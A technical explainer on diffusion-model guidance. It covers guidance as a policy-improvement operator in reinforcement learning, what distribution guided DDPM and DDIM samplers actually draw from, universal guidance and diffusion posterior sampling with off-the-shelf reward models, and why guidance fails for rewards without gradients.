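In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses an action a in each state s to collect as much reward as possible over time. A diffusion model can serve as the policy by generating the action from noise. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows how guidance can make such a policy better than the behaviour it learned from.

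Let π̂(a | s) be the policy that imitates the training data. Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after taking action a and then following π̂, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions of π̂. (This V is not the soft value.) The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than average. Frans and colleagues consider new policies of the form

π(a | s) ∝ π̂(a | s) f(A(s, a))

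where f is never negative and never decreases as A grows. They prove that any such policy collects at least as much expected reward as π̂. In a given state, the new policy's average Q is E[Q f(A)] / E[f(A)], with both expectations taken over the actions of π̂. Since f(A) never falls when Q rises, the two cannot be negatively correlated, so E[Q f(A)] is at least E[Q] E[f(A)] and the new average is at least V(s). A standard theorem extends this from single decisions to whole sequences. If the new policy's actions are at least as good on average in every state, its total expected reward is at least as high.

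To use guidance, Frans and colleagues define a label "optimal" whose probability is proportional to f(A). Guiding towards this label with scale γ corresponds to the policy π̂(a | s) f(A(s, a))^γ. The proof covers every γ ≥ 0 because f^γ, like f, never decreases. With f(A) = exp(A), this policy is the tilted distribution, with the advantage as the reward and γ as λ. The same trained network can be sampled with any value of γ, whereas other methods fix this strength during training.

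The theorem guarantees an improvement over π̂, but not that a larger γ is better than a smaller one. It also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling from the product, which guidance with γ above 1 does not achieve in general. Dufour and colleagues present a similar equivalence as a theorem for their image model, and the same caveat applies.

Frans and colleagues first tested the method on 17 simulated tasks, using a learned value function to label each action by whether its advantage was at least zero. The method was best or tied for best on 13 tasks. On one task, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the better of two other diffusion-based methods. Some of the averages are very uncertain because there were only four training runs per task.

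Frans and colleagues found that changing the guidance scale γ could improve performance, although in theory it should have had no effect here. The label corresponds to an f that is either 0 or 1, and raising 0 or 1 to a positive power changes nothing. The policy-improvement argument therefore explains why conditioning on good actions helps, but not why guidance beyond γ = 1 helps further.

The second experiment needed no value function. The label was a goal, a state that the recorded robot later reached, and the policy learned to imitate the actions that led to it. This common method is equivalent to γ = 1. Raising γ to 3 increased average success on 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it on three. Success rose from 4% to 30% on the largest point-maze task and from 13% to 37% on an image-based block-moving task.

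### Reward labels on real robots

Frans and colleagues worked only in simulation. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to real robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. People judged whether each attempt had succeeded, which gave a reward with no gradient. A value network learned from these judgements to predict how many steps remained until success. Actions whose advantage exceeded a threshold got a text label marking the advantage as positive, and the robot always received that label at sampling time. On the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

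The labels may not explain the whole gain, because the training data also included new attempts and human corrections. But the data alone does not explain it, since a policy-gradient method did significantly worse with the same robot data.

These robots ran at γ = 1 by default. Amin and colleagues warn that high guidance scales can push actions to the extremes of their range and make the robot behave aggressively. They preferred to control the strength through the threshold for a positive label. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a later study with 96 robots, also uses γ = 1 in its version of the method, while *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) applies classifier-free guidance to the actions. Its second pass drops only the advantage label and keeps the camera images and the instruction, so the difference between the passes isolates the effect of the advantage.

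### What reward labels cost

The main drawback of training with reward labels is the work required before sampling. *TFG-Flow* (2025) points out that conditional models need labelled data and cannot take on a new task after training. A new reward therefore means scoring the data again and retraining. Dufour and colleagues found that fine-tuning an existing model on reward labels worked almost as well as training from scratch, which reduces the work of retraining but not of scoring. If a simulator takes one minute per example, scoring a million examples takes almost two years of computing time.

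Rare high scores are harder to learn from. If one example in 10,000 has the top label, a dataset of a million contains only 100 of them, too few to learn much about what they have in common. A larger γ does not help, because it also multiplies the error in the difference between the two predictions. Wider bins put more examples under the top label, but the label then covers lower scores too.

The goal-reaching experiment by Frans and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that guidance mostly strengthens abilities the model already has. On the six tasks where the comparable policy without extra guidance succeeded at most 1% of the time, guidance raised success to at most 3%, though those tasks may also be hard for other reasons.

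One remedy is to create better data. Amin and colleagues run the improved robot, label its new attempts and retrain, so later rounds can learn from successes missing from the original data. Each round requires generating and scoring new samples.

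## What distribution guided sampling draws from

Papers often describe guidance as sampling from a sharpened version of the conditional distribution:

p_γ(x_0 | c) ∝ p(x_0 | c)^γ p(x_0)^(1−γ)

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), for example, gives such a description, qualified with "approximately". By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side is proportional to p(x_0) p(c | x_0)^γ, the unconditional model tilted by the reward log p(c | x_0) with λ = γ. With a perfect network and infinitely small steps, guidance samples exactly from this tilted target at γ = 1, which is ordinary conditional sampling, but generally not at γ > 1.

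### Sharpening and adding noise in the wrong order

The guided score at step t is γ ∇log p_t(x_t | c) + (1−γ) ∇log p_t(x_t). This is the score of p_t(x_t | c)^γ p_t(x_t)^(1−γ), and *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the tilted distribution in this form, one noise level at a time. Here the sharpening is applied to distributions that already contain noise. To sample from the sharpened clean distribution, a sampler instead needs the score of the distribution obtained by adding noise after sharpening.

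A one-dimensional Gaussian example shows the difference. Suppose the conditional and unconditional distributions both have mean zero, with variances 1 and 4, and γ = 2. Raising a Gaussian to a power multiplies its precision (one over the variance) by that power, so the sharpened clean distribution has precision 2/1 − 1/4 = 1.75 and variance 0.57. Adding noise of variance 1, without shrinking the clean sample for simplicity, should raise this variance to 1.57. But the noisy conditional and unconditional distributions have variances 2 and 5, and sharpening them gives precision 2/2 − 1/5 = 0.8 and variance 1.25. The guided score therefore pulls towards the mean about 26% too strongly at this noise level.

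The same error appears in the soft value. The correct soft value for the sharpened target is log E[p(c | x_0)^γ | x_t]. Guidance instead uses γ log p(c | x_t), which equals γ log E[p(c | x_0) | x_t], so it takes the power after averaging rather than before. Suppose a noisy state is equally likely to become an image with class probability 0.9 or one with 0.1. At γ = 2, the average of the squares is 0.41, but the square of the average is only 0.25. Guidance gives this state the same value as one that is certain to become an image with class probability 0.5, so it undervalues states that could still lead to a high class probability.

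### Two samplers, two distributions

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved a similar Gaussian case exactly, with conditional variance 1 and unconditional variance 2. Their formulas give these variances for the final samples:

| Guidance scale γ | Sharpened distribution | Guided DDPM | Guided DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
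| 4 | 0.400 | 0.283 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.222 | 0.133 | 0.008 |

Both samplers produce too little variety, and DDIM is much worse at high guidance scales. Its variance halves each time γ rises by 1, while the DDPM variance settles at about half that of the sharpened distribution. Without guidance, the two samplers produce the same distribution because the fresh noise in DDPM exactly offsets its stronger pull along the score. Guidance breaks this balance because the guided score is not the score of the distribution that the samples currently follow.

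In the earlier example with unconditional variance 4, the same method gives a variance of 0.44 for DDPM and 0.25 for DDIM at γ = 2, instead of 0.57. The DDIM variance matches that of a sharpened distribution with γ = 5, so guidance may sample from a sharpened distribution with a larger γ than the user set.

A second case from Bradley and Nakkiran rules this out. Two equally common classes form clusters of variance 1 around −3 and 3. The clusters barely overlap, so the classifier already assigns almost all the probability to the correct class near either centre, and sharpening leaves the requested cluster nearly unchanged for any γ above 1. Yet in simulations with exact scores, guided DDPM shifted the cluster's mean, and guided DDIM both shifted the cluster and made it lopsided. The clusters overlap at high noise, so guidance pushes samples away from the other class there, even though the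 clusters are well separated once the noise is removed.

The problem extends beyond Gaussian noise to masked diffusion models, which hide parts of a sequence and reveal them step by step. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports an example in which guided sampling does not draw from the tilted distribution at any guidance strength.

### Guided DDPM as denoising plus Langevin steps

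Langevin dynamics samples from a distribution by repeatedly taking a small step along its score and adding a little fresh noise. Bradley and Nakkiran show that guided DDPM contains such a step. Write s_c for the conditional score and s_u for the unconditional one. In the limit of small steps, guided DDPM moves the sample by β_t times the guided score, while an ordinary DDIM step towards the conditional distribution uses only ½β_t s_c. Subtracting the second from the first leaves β_t times

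γ s_c + (1−γ) s_u − ½ s_c = ½ [(2γ−1) s_c + (2−2γ) s_u]

The bracketed term is the score of the noisy distribution sharpened with the power 2γ−1 instead of γ. Together with DDPM's fresh noise, it forms a small Langevin step towards that distribution. Each guided DDPM step therefore combines an unguided DDIM step with a Langevin step towards a sharper distribution than the user requested.

At γ = 2, the Langevin step targets a distribution with power 3. In the example with unconditional variance 4, the clean distribution with power 3 has variance 0.40. Guided DDPM gives 0.44, which is closer to 0.40 than to the intended distribution's 0.57. It does not reach 0.40 because one Langevin step per noise level is too few to converge.

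Enough Langevin steps at every noise level would bring the samples to the sharpened clean distribution, since the order of noising and sharpening no longer matters once the noise is gone. Particle methods instead correct the error by weighting and resampling partly denoised samples. In tests with the image model Stable Diffusion XL, Bradley and Nakkiran found that more Langevin steps tended to improve image quality. Each step requires additional network calls, however. Their account does not cover guided DDIM, which is more common in practice.

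### Guidance raises confidence on average

Guided samplers tend to produce samples that a classifier assigns more confidently to the requested class, even though they don't draw from the sharpened distribution. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, proved this for classes that are Gaussian clusters of the same round shape. They compared a guided and an unguided sample that start from the same noise. If the cluster centres lie in nearly perpendicular directions from some common point, the guided sample is at least as likely to belong to the requested class as the unguided one. This holds for DDIM, and for DDPM if both runs also share the noise added at each step. With two classes, the result holds wherever the centres are.

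The condition on the centres matters when there are more classes. Wu and colleagues show that when three clusters lie in a row, strong guidance towards the middle one can split it in two if sampling uses a finite number of DDIM steps.

In *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) drop the assumption of Gaussian clusters and prove a weaker guarantee for general data distributions. They show that guidance lowers the expected reciprocal of the classifier probability, E[1/p(c | x_0)]. The reciprocal comes from Bayes' rule, which gives p(x_0) ∝ p(x_0 | c) / p(c | x_0). The unconditional distribution is therefore the conditional one with extra weight on samples that look unlike class c, and guidance pushes samples away from the unconditional distribution.

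A sample with class probability 0.9 counts as 1.1 in this average, and one with probability 0.01 counts as 100. The samples with the lowest class probabilities therefore affect the average most, so guidance can lower it by removing a few of them, even while slightly reducing the class probability of other samples. In a test by Jiao and colleagues with 20,000 ImageNet samples per guidance scale, some samples at every scale ended with a lower class probability than their unguided counterparts.

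The theorem covers the stochastic sampler in continuous time with exact scores, and a further result shows that it holds approximately when the steps and score errors are small. The theorem compares guided with unguided sampling, so it does not imply that a larger γ is better than a smaller one, although the average kept improving with γ in the experiments.

### Where diversity goes

Wu and colleagues also prove that, for Gaussian clusters, guided DDIM samples have no more entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) than unguided ones. This holds for any cluster centres.

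Exact sampling from the sharpened distribution would reduce variety too. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, compare the gain from guidance, which is the rise in the average of log p(c | x_t), with the KL divergence from the conditional distribution. At each noise level, the sharpened noisy distribution gives the largest gain possible for its divergence. Along this optimum, each further unit of gain adds γ−1 units of divergence, so the divergence added per unit increases with γ. The divergence from the unconditional distribution grows by the sum of the gain and the divergence from the conditional distribution, so even an ideal sampler loses variety as confidence rises.

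With DiT and the class "zebra", Metzer and colleagues found that guided samples had a higher cost than the optimum for the same gain at every guidance scale they tested. Their calculation treats the trained network's predictions as exact, so the measured gap is only an estimate.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the distribution that guided DDIM samples from in the limit of small steps:

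p̂(x_0) ∝ p(x_0 | c)^γ p(x_0)^(1−γ) exp(−½ γ(γ−1) ∫ β_s ‖∇log p_s(x_s | c) − ∇log p_s(x_s)‖² ds)

The integral runs along the deterministic path that leads to x_0. The formula multiplies the sharpened distribution by a factor that penalizes samples whose paths pass through states where the two scores differ strongly. In the example with unconditional variance 4, this factor is exp(−1.125 x_0²). Multiplying it by the sharpened density, which is proportional to exp(−0.875 x_0²), gives exp(−2 x_0²), a Gaussian with variance 0.25, the value found earlier for DDIM.

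The penalty can remove parts of the requested class. Jiang and Ma placed ten points on a circle and gave four neighbouring points twice the conditional probability of the rest. The sharpened distribution gives these four equal shares at any γ, but with guided DDIM at γ = 9, the rarest of the four appeared only a tenth as often as the most common, and the two outer points almost never appeared. The formula predicted the observed shares closely enough that reassigning about 2% of the samples would have made them match. A plausible reason is that noisy states near the outer points could also lead to disfavoured neighbours, so the label changes the score more there.

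Strong guidance does not have to remove all variety. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, analysed a conditional distribution made of several Gaussian clusters and an unconditional distribution simplified to a single Gaussian. In this model, guided DDIM exaggerates what distinguishes each cluster and concentrates samples around the sample that starting noise of exactly zero would produce. This concentration has a limit that does not depend on the guidance strength γ.

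The theory was tested on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, using prompts whose unguided images split almost evenly between two variants, such as a subject facing left or right. As γ rose, the variant predicted by the theory became more common, but some variety remained even at high γ. The single-Gaussian assumption suits models whose unconditional samples are poor, so models with better unconditional samples might behave differently.

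### Oversaturation and guidance schedules

The outward push seen with two clusters may also explain why strongly guided images have oversaturated colours. *Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a class lies on the outer edge of a Gaussian mixture, guided DDIM sends each sample further outward than unguided DDIM does from the same noise. In images generated with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the length of the compressed image vector and the colour saturation rose with γ. Jin and colleagues therefore rotate the predicted clean sample towards the prompt and limit changes in its length. If the classes overlap, exact sampling would still shift samples outward somewhat, because sharpening favours samples far from other classes.

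Another remedy is to vary γ over the course of sampling. In the formula by Jiang and Ma, the noise rate β_s multiplies the effect of guidance, and it is 200 times larger at the start of sampling than at the end. They argue that a constant γ therefore puts too much guidance into the noisy steps that settle layout and colour. Their schedule is

γ_t = 1 + C (γ̄ − 1) (1−ᾱ_t) √ᾱ_t / β_t

where γ̄ is the nominal scale and C keeps the total amount of guidance the same as at constant γ̄. Dividing by β_t offsets the noise rate, √ᾱ_t reduces guidance where x_t contains little signal, and 1−ᾱ_t reduces it near the end, where errors in the predicted noise turn into large errors in the score.

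The factor of 200 overstates the imbalance. By Tweedie's formula, the difference between the two scores is √ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t) times the difference between the two predicted clean samples. The score difference therefore almost vanishes at the highest noise levels, which offsets much of the larger β_t. The formula thus motivates the schedule but does not show that the schedule is optimal.

In experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and eight DDIM steps, the schedule mainly made strong guidance less harmful. At a nominal scale of 23, it lowered FID from 82.3 to 74.5 and average saturation from 0.47 to 0.33, the same as in real photographs. At a scale of 7, where constant guidance had its best FID, the two methods had almost the same FID, 67.7 for constant guidance and 67.9 for the schedule. The schedule preserved somewhat more variety at that scale. Its Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct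 images in a set of 16, was 5.71, compared with 5.40 for constant guidance.

### How far "reward-steered" is accurate

Jiao and colleagues extend their theorem to other rewards. They train a second denoiser on the same data but weight each example's loss by exp(λ r(x_0)), so that it learns the score of the noised tilted distribution. The sampler adds w times the difference between this score and the base model's. That difference is ∇V_t, the ideal guidance term, so with exact scores and w = 1 the sampler draws from the tilted distribution. Any positive w raises the expected value of exp(λ r(x_0)) above its value under the base model.

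As with reward labels, training requires only the values of r. One test used a reward of 10 inside a vertical strip of the plane and 0 outside, so the reward's gradient was zero almost everywhere. With large w, nearly all samples landed in the strip. The test was a toy problem with 1,000 data points and exact scores, so it did not test learning from rare high rewards.

The term "reward-steered" therefore correctly describes the direction of the change. For class labels, guidance provably improves an average measure of confidence, and the extension gives a similar guarantee for other rewards if the sampler uses the right guidance term. But the term is misleading if it suggests that the guidance scale sets the strength of a known tilt. At γ = 2, DDPM and DDIM draw from different distributions, and neither is the tilted distribution with λ = 2. *REPA-G* (2026) gives the same warning about guidance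 that uses a similarity score as the reward.

Sampling exactly from the tilted distribution might not give better images either. These theorems mostly assume exact scores, whereas the ImageNet results suggested that guidance works partly by offsetting the network's errors. In a small example by Bradley and Nakkiran, the network had learned the score well only near the largest cluster, and guidance made its samples more accurate by concentrating them there.

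## Universal guidance with off-the-shelf reward models

Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance both require new training for each new kind of target. Many public networks already recognise faces, locate objects or compare an image with a caption, and any of them could serve as a reward model. But their developers trained them on clean images, so they give no useful guidance when applied directly to the noisy image x_t.

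Retraining the network on noisy images solves this, and other researchers have done so for CLIP, but it takes a lot of compute. The sampler can avoid retraining by changing the network's input. The denoiser already computes a predicted clean sample x̂_0(x_t) at every step, so the network can score that prediction and the sampler can differentiate the score with respect to x_t.

### Diffusion posterior sampling

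The idea comes from inverse problems, where the task is to reconstruct an image from an incomplete or damaged measurement. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*, write the measurement as y = A(x_0) + noise, where A might blur the image or delete most of its pixels. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the reward is

r(x_0) = log p(y | x_0) = −‖y − A(x_0)‖² / (2σ²) + constant

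With λ = 1, the tilted distribution is the posterior, the distribution of images given the measurement. The soft value is then log E[p(y | x_0) | x_t]. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) replaces the average likelihood in this expression with the likelihood of the average image x̂_0(x_t), which gives log p(y | x̂_0(x_t)).

For any differentiable reward, the chain rule gives the gradient as

∇_{x_t} r(x̂_0(x_t)) = Jᵀ ∇r(x̂_0)

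where J is the matrix of derivatives of x̂_0 with respect to x_t. Computing it means backpropagating through the reward model and then through the denoiser. Differentiating Tweedie's formula shows what the second part contributes:

J = (√ᾱ_t / (1−ᾱ_t)) Cov[x_0 | x_t]

Backpropagating through the denoiser therefore multiplies the reward's gradient by the covariance of the possible clean samples given x_t. Guidance then strongly affects features that x_t leaves undetermined and barely changes those it has already determined. If the possible clean samples are Gaussian and the reward is linear, this gives exactly the ideal guidance.

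At each timestep, DPS takes an ordinary DDPM step and then subtracts ζ_t ∇_{x_t} ‖y − A(x̂_0(x_t))‖². Chung and colleagues found that sampling was most stable when they set ζ_t to a constant divided by ‖y − A(x̂_0)‖. The noise level σ then no longer appears in the update, so the guidance strength is tuned rather than derived from the posterior.

They tested DPS on 1,000 faces and 1,000 ImageNet photographs with noisy measurements. When enlarging faces fourfold, it reached an FID of 39.35, against 62.15 for the next best method. It barely led on ImageNet images with Gaussian blur, at 62.72 against 63.02. DPS also handled nonlinear problems, including one in which A was a neural network that simulated uneven blur. Its FID on that problem was 41.86, against 63.18 for the next best method.

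*Guided Diffusion by Optimized Loss Functions on Relaxed Parameters* (2026) explains that setting the likelihood proportional to exp(−loss) extends DPS to arbitrary loss functions, so the update does not require a physical measurement. *Adaptive Moments are Surprisingly Effective for Plug-and-Play Diffusion Sampling* (2026) states that the guidance model can be any function of clean data, as long as it is differentiable.

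### The universal guidance algorithm

*Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal, Chu and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to recognition networks and added two components. Its loss ℓ measures how far a network's output for an image is from the user's target, so the reward is r = −ℓ.

**Forward guidance** changes the predicted noise to

ε̃(x_t) = ε̂(x_t) − s_0 √(1−ᾱ_t) ∇_{x_t} r(x̂_0(x_t))

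This is the DDIM form of classifier guidance, but it replaces the noise-trained classifier's log probability with the score of the predicted clean sample, so the reward model does not need training on noisy images. However, Bansal and colleagues found that it sometimes produced realistic images that did not match the target well. Raising s_0 could make sampling unstable, because the image moved away from realistic ones faster than the denoiser could correct it.

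**Backward guidance** improves the match by working on the predicted clean sample directly. Starting from Δ = 0, it takes m gradient steps to find a change Δ that lowers ℓ at x̂_0 + Δ. It then asks which noise prediction would have produced this altered image from the same x_t. Solving x_t = √ᾱ_t (x̂_0 + Δ) + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε̃ for ε̃ gives

ε̃(x_t) = ε̂(x_t) − √(ᾱ_t / (1−ᾱ_t)) Δ

When both kinds of guidance are active, the sampler subtracts the Δ term from the noise prediction that forward guidance has already changed. Each of the m steps takes less compute than forward guidance because it differentiates only the reward model. But these steps lose the covariance factor, so Δ can change features about which the base model has little uncertainty left. This also raises the adversarial risk seen in classifier guidance, and only the later denoising steps counteract it.

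**Self-recurrence** addresses the artefacts that guidance leaves behind. After computing x_{t−1}, the sampler adds enough noise to return to level t,

x_t′ = √(ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1}) x_{t−1} + √(1−ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1}) ε′

and repeats the guided step, k times in all. Without guidance, an exact DDPM step followed by this noising would leave the distribution of x_t unchanged. The repetitions therefore give the base model more chances to repair the image at the same noise level. They also multiply the whole cost of sampling by k.

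### Experiments with four kinds of network

The 2023 paper supports its claims only with sample images. The conference version, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2024), added measurements. The main experiments guided Stable Diffusion, which also received a text prompt. This model works on compressed images, so the sampler decoded each predicted clean sample before scoring it. Forward guidance was enough here, and all these runs used m = 0:

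| Reward network | s_0 | k | Match with the target | CLIP similarity to the prompt, without and with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 400 | 10 | 0.898 (mean overlap) | 0.247, 0.249 |
| Face recognition | 20,000 | 2 | 0.642 (face similarity) | 0.287, 0.234 |
| Object detection | 100 | 3 | 0.634 (mAP@50) | 0.263, 0.246 |

The segmentation network outlines objects, and the segmentation score is the area where the requested and detected regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The detection score, mAP@50, counts a box as correct if this ratio is at least 0.5. For faces, a similarity above 0.5 generally means the same person. Bansal and colleagues give no matching scores for unguided images, so the table does not show how much guidance improved the match. At least for segmentation, guidance and scoring also appear to use the same network, so a high score could partly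 reflect that network's errors.

Face guidance reduced agreement with the prompt the most. A separate test with the segmentation network shows the same trade-off as s_0 varies. At k = 10, raising s_0 from 10 to 200 increased the overlap from 0.57 to 0.89 with almost no change in CLIP similarity. Raising it further to 800 added only 0.03 to the overlap, while CLIP similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.18.

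Another experiment used CLIP as the reward. Stable Diffusion received an empty prompt, so the text influenced the image only through guidance, with s_0 = 10, k = 8 and no backward guidance. On 20 prompts with 10 images each, the average CLIP score was 0.2632, compared with 0.2818 for ordinary text-conditional sampling. Bansal and colleagues call the two similar, but text-conditional sampling scored higher even though the guidance was designed to increase CLIP similarity.

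Backward guidance improved results for an unconditional ImageNet model, which had no prompt to guide generation. For two layouts of object boxes, adding it to forward guidance raised mAP@50 from 0.39 to 0.90 and from 0.18 to 0.36. Three other demonstrations are supported only by example images: copying the style of a reference picture, guiding the ImageNet model with CLIP towards subjects outside its training data, and filling in missing regions with several rewards at once. The last also used Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier, so not all of its guidance came from off-the-shelf networks.

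### Running time

Backpropagating through the denoiser roughly doubles sampling time and memory, according to *Enhancing Image Layout Control with Loss-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024). Self-recurrence adds much more time. In *Conditional Image Generation with Pretrained Generative Model*, Shrestha and Xie (2023) timed universal guidance with CLIP on an ImageNet model. Raising k from 1 to 10 lengthened a run from under 7 minutes to 68 minutes, while raising m from 0 to 100 lengthened it by 6% to 21%, depending on k.

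Bansal and colleagues write that a larger k always improves quality, but Shrestha and Xie's FID improved from 338 at k = 1 to 285 at k = 5, then worsened to about 300 at k = 10 and 15. Some of their images at high k also had odd artefacts. All these FIDs are very poor, so they are weak evidence for any exact best k.

In a separate comparison, full guidance took 13 times as long as unguided sampling. Guiding only the first 60% of the steps cut that time by 46%, with little visible loss. Guiding only the last steps worked much less well, because the early steps largely determine what the image will show.

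### The bias of scoring an average

The early steps are also where the score of the predicted clean sample is least reliable, because x_t could still become several different things.

Suppose the clean sample can only be −1 or 1, and the reward is r(x_0) = −2(x_0 − 1)², which is 0 for the good outcome and −8 for the bad one. Let q be the probability that x_t leads to the good outcome. The predicted clean sample is then x̂_0 = 2q − 1, a value that no finished sample ever takes unless q is 0 or 1. With λ = 1, the two quantities are

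- soft value: log(q + (1−q) exp(−8))
- reward of the predicted clean sample: −8(1−q)²

At q = ½, the soft value is −0.69 and the reward of the prediction is −2. Guidance depends on their slopes, which differ more: the soft value rises by 2 per unit of q and the reward of the prediction by 8. Since q depends on x_t the same way in both cases, guidance that uses the reward of the prediction pushes towards the good outcome four times as hard as it should.

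Guidance can also push the sample when no push is needed. The reward r(x_0) = x_0² is the same for both outcomes, so the ideal push is zero. But the reward of the prediction is (2q−1)², and following its gradient drives the sample towards whichever outcome is already more likely.

Chung and colleagues give an upper bound on the error in the likelihood, but the bound as printed fails in the first example, which is equivalent to measuring x_0 with noise σ = 0.5 and observing y = 1. The average likelihood exceeds the likelihood at the average by 0.29, while the bound allows only 0.11. The bound fails because it contains a factor of exp(−1/(2σ²)), which makes it vanish for very precise measurements. The steepest slope of a Gaussian density grows as 1/σ², so a corrected bound is loosest for those measurements. Their conclusion that noisier measurements make the approximation safer still holds.

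Gleich and Schmidler (2026), in *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance*, illustrate the bias with eight clusters in a ring. At high noise, the predicted clean sample lies near the empty centre. At moderate noise, only two clusters remain plausible, and the prediction falls near the wrong one. They also point out that when few clean samples satisfy a yes/no reward, the prediction at high noise almost certainly does not satisfy it, so the estimated chance of success is zero even though the true chance is not.

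A second, smaller error arises because the network's x̂_0 only approximates the true average, as *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) notes. Guidance can also fail in practice when the reward contains little information. *ReGuidance* (Karan, Shah and Chen, 2025) reports that DPS and its variants then drift away from realistic images, for instance in inverse problems with very noisy measurements.

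### Averaging over several clean samples

The direct remedy is to score several possible clean samples and average the results before taking the logarithm. *Loss-Guided Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Controllable Generation* (2023) proposed a cheap version, which draws the samples from a Gaussian distribution centred on x̂_0:

V_t(x_t) ≈ log (1/n) Σ_i exp(λ r(x̂_0(x_t) + ρ_t z_i))

Here z_1, …, z_n are standard Gaussian noise and ρ_t sets the spread of the samples. The n samples share one pass through the denoiser, so the only extra computation is evaluating the reward model and its gradient n times.

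In the two-outcome example at q = ½, drawing many samples from a Gaussian with the correct mean and spread gives a value of −1.20 and a slope of 1.6, which is much closer to the correct slope of 2 than the 8 from the single prediction. Some error remains however many samples one draws, because most of them fall at values other than the two possible outcomes, −1 and 1. Gleich and Schmidler also object that a single Gaussian cannot represent several separate outcomes.

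Drawing from the true distribution of clean samples removes this error. *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (2026) studies diffusion over functions, where that distribution is a known Gaussian that is easy to sample. Even one sample per step gave better results than DPS. Image models have no closed form for this distribution, so each sample requires running the remaining denoising steps.

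The number of samples can also be large. Under the bound that Gleich and Schmidler use, estimating a 1% chance of success to within half its value, with 90% confidence, takes about 4,000 samples. They reduce the computation with multilevel Monte Carlo, which averages many runs with few denoising steps and corrects the result with fewer, longer runs.

They use the values of the improved estimate to weight and resample particles. They do not differentiate the estimate to approximate the gradient of the soft value, because backpropagating through whole denoising runs is numerically unstable and takes too much memory. Their proposals can still use gradient guidance.

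### Crystal structures

Researchers have also used universal guidance outside image generation. In *Fine-tuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation*, de Lambilly, Baturin and colleagues (2026) applied it to MatterGen, a diffusion model that generates crystals. They used 1,000 denoising steps, three recurrences and two backward steps, and skipped the recurrences during the noisiest tenth of sampling. They also rescaled each gradient to a fixed length because the losses had different units.

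One target was dense boron, with a volume of 7.0 cubic ångströms per atom. About 60% of the guided structures came within 0.25 of this value, compared with about 20% of the unguided ones. But each guided structure took 4.6 times as much computation to generate. The computation needed for 100 guided structures, about 60 of them within that range, would produce 460 unguided structures, about 92 of them within that range.

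Other targets specified how many phosphorus atoms should surround each copper atom in compounds of copper, silicon and phosphorus. De Lambilly and colleagues filtered the results for structures that were new, distinct and close to stable. For four neighbours, guidance raised the share of generated structures that passed every filter and matched the target from 11.9% to 16.3%. For three neighbours, it raised the share that matched before filtering from 14% to 43%, but the final share fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. For the rare case of six neighbours, none of 706 guided structures passed the filters and matched the target, compared with 7 of 2,500 unguided ones, though the unguided rate would yield only about two in 706. The researchers suggest that guidance may find geometries that satisfy the loss but lack the surroundings that would make them stable.

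### What "universal" covers

The number of neighbours around an atom is a whole number, so de Lambilly and colleagues had to replace it with a smooth function of the atoms' positions to guide towards it. Bansal and colleagues had a similar problem with a reward that locates a face and then compares it with a reference. The locating step uses a non-differentiable rule to discard overlapping detections, so they treated the resulting crop as fixed and differentiated only the comparison network.

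"Universal" therefore means any differentiable network or loss, a condition Bansal and colleagues state. Universal guidance removes the need for a classifier trained on noisy images, but it still needs the reward's gradient. If the face reward had been the number of faces in the image, there would have been no comparison network to differentiate.

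## Why guidance fails when the reward has no gradient

A reward can lack a usable gradient because it is flat, because it is a black box, or because the data are discrete. Universal guidance fails in all three cases, while the other guidance methods have different problems in each.

### Three obstacles

Suppose x_0 lists the volume of every possible note in a piano piece, from 0 to 1, and the reward compares the number of notes above a small volume threshold with a target. Raising one note from 0.50 to 0.51 doesn't change the count, so the derivative is zero. Differentiation software returns zeros for such a reward without raising an error, and the reward has no effect on sampling. In *Symbolic Music Generation with Non-Differentiable Rule Guided Diffusion*, guidance through a note count missed the target by about as much as no guidance.

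Li and colleagues cite docking programs such as Vina and Rosetta as rewards that matter in molecule design but cannot be differentiated. A docking score may well change smoothly as the atoms move, but the program returns only the score. Outside services and human ratings pose the same problem. Sometimes only part of the reward is non-differentiable. Uehara and colleagues note that many learned reward models take as input molecular fingerprints, which list the substructures a molecule contains. Such a model is differentiable with respect to the fingerprint, but the step that computes the fingerprint from the molecule is not differentiable.

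*Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Schiff, Sahoo et al., 2024) explains that standard guidance needs gradients with respect to the data, which do not exist for discrete data. DNA, for example, consists of four letters, and nothing lies between a sequence with an A in some position and the same sequence with a C there. Discrete diffusion models add noise by replacing letters with random ones or with a mask symbol, so x_t is also a sequence of symbols. Even the soft value then has no gradient, whereas with Gaussian noise it always has one.

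A single reward can combine all three obstacles. For example, the number of rings in a molecule is a count, chemistry software computes it, and many models represent the molecule as a string of characters.

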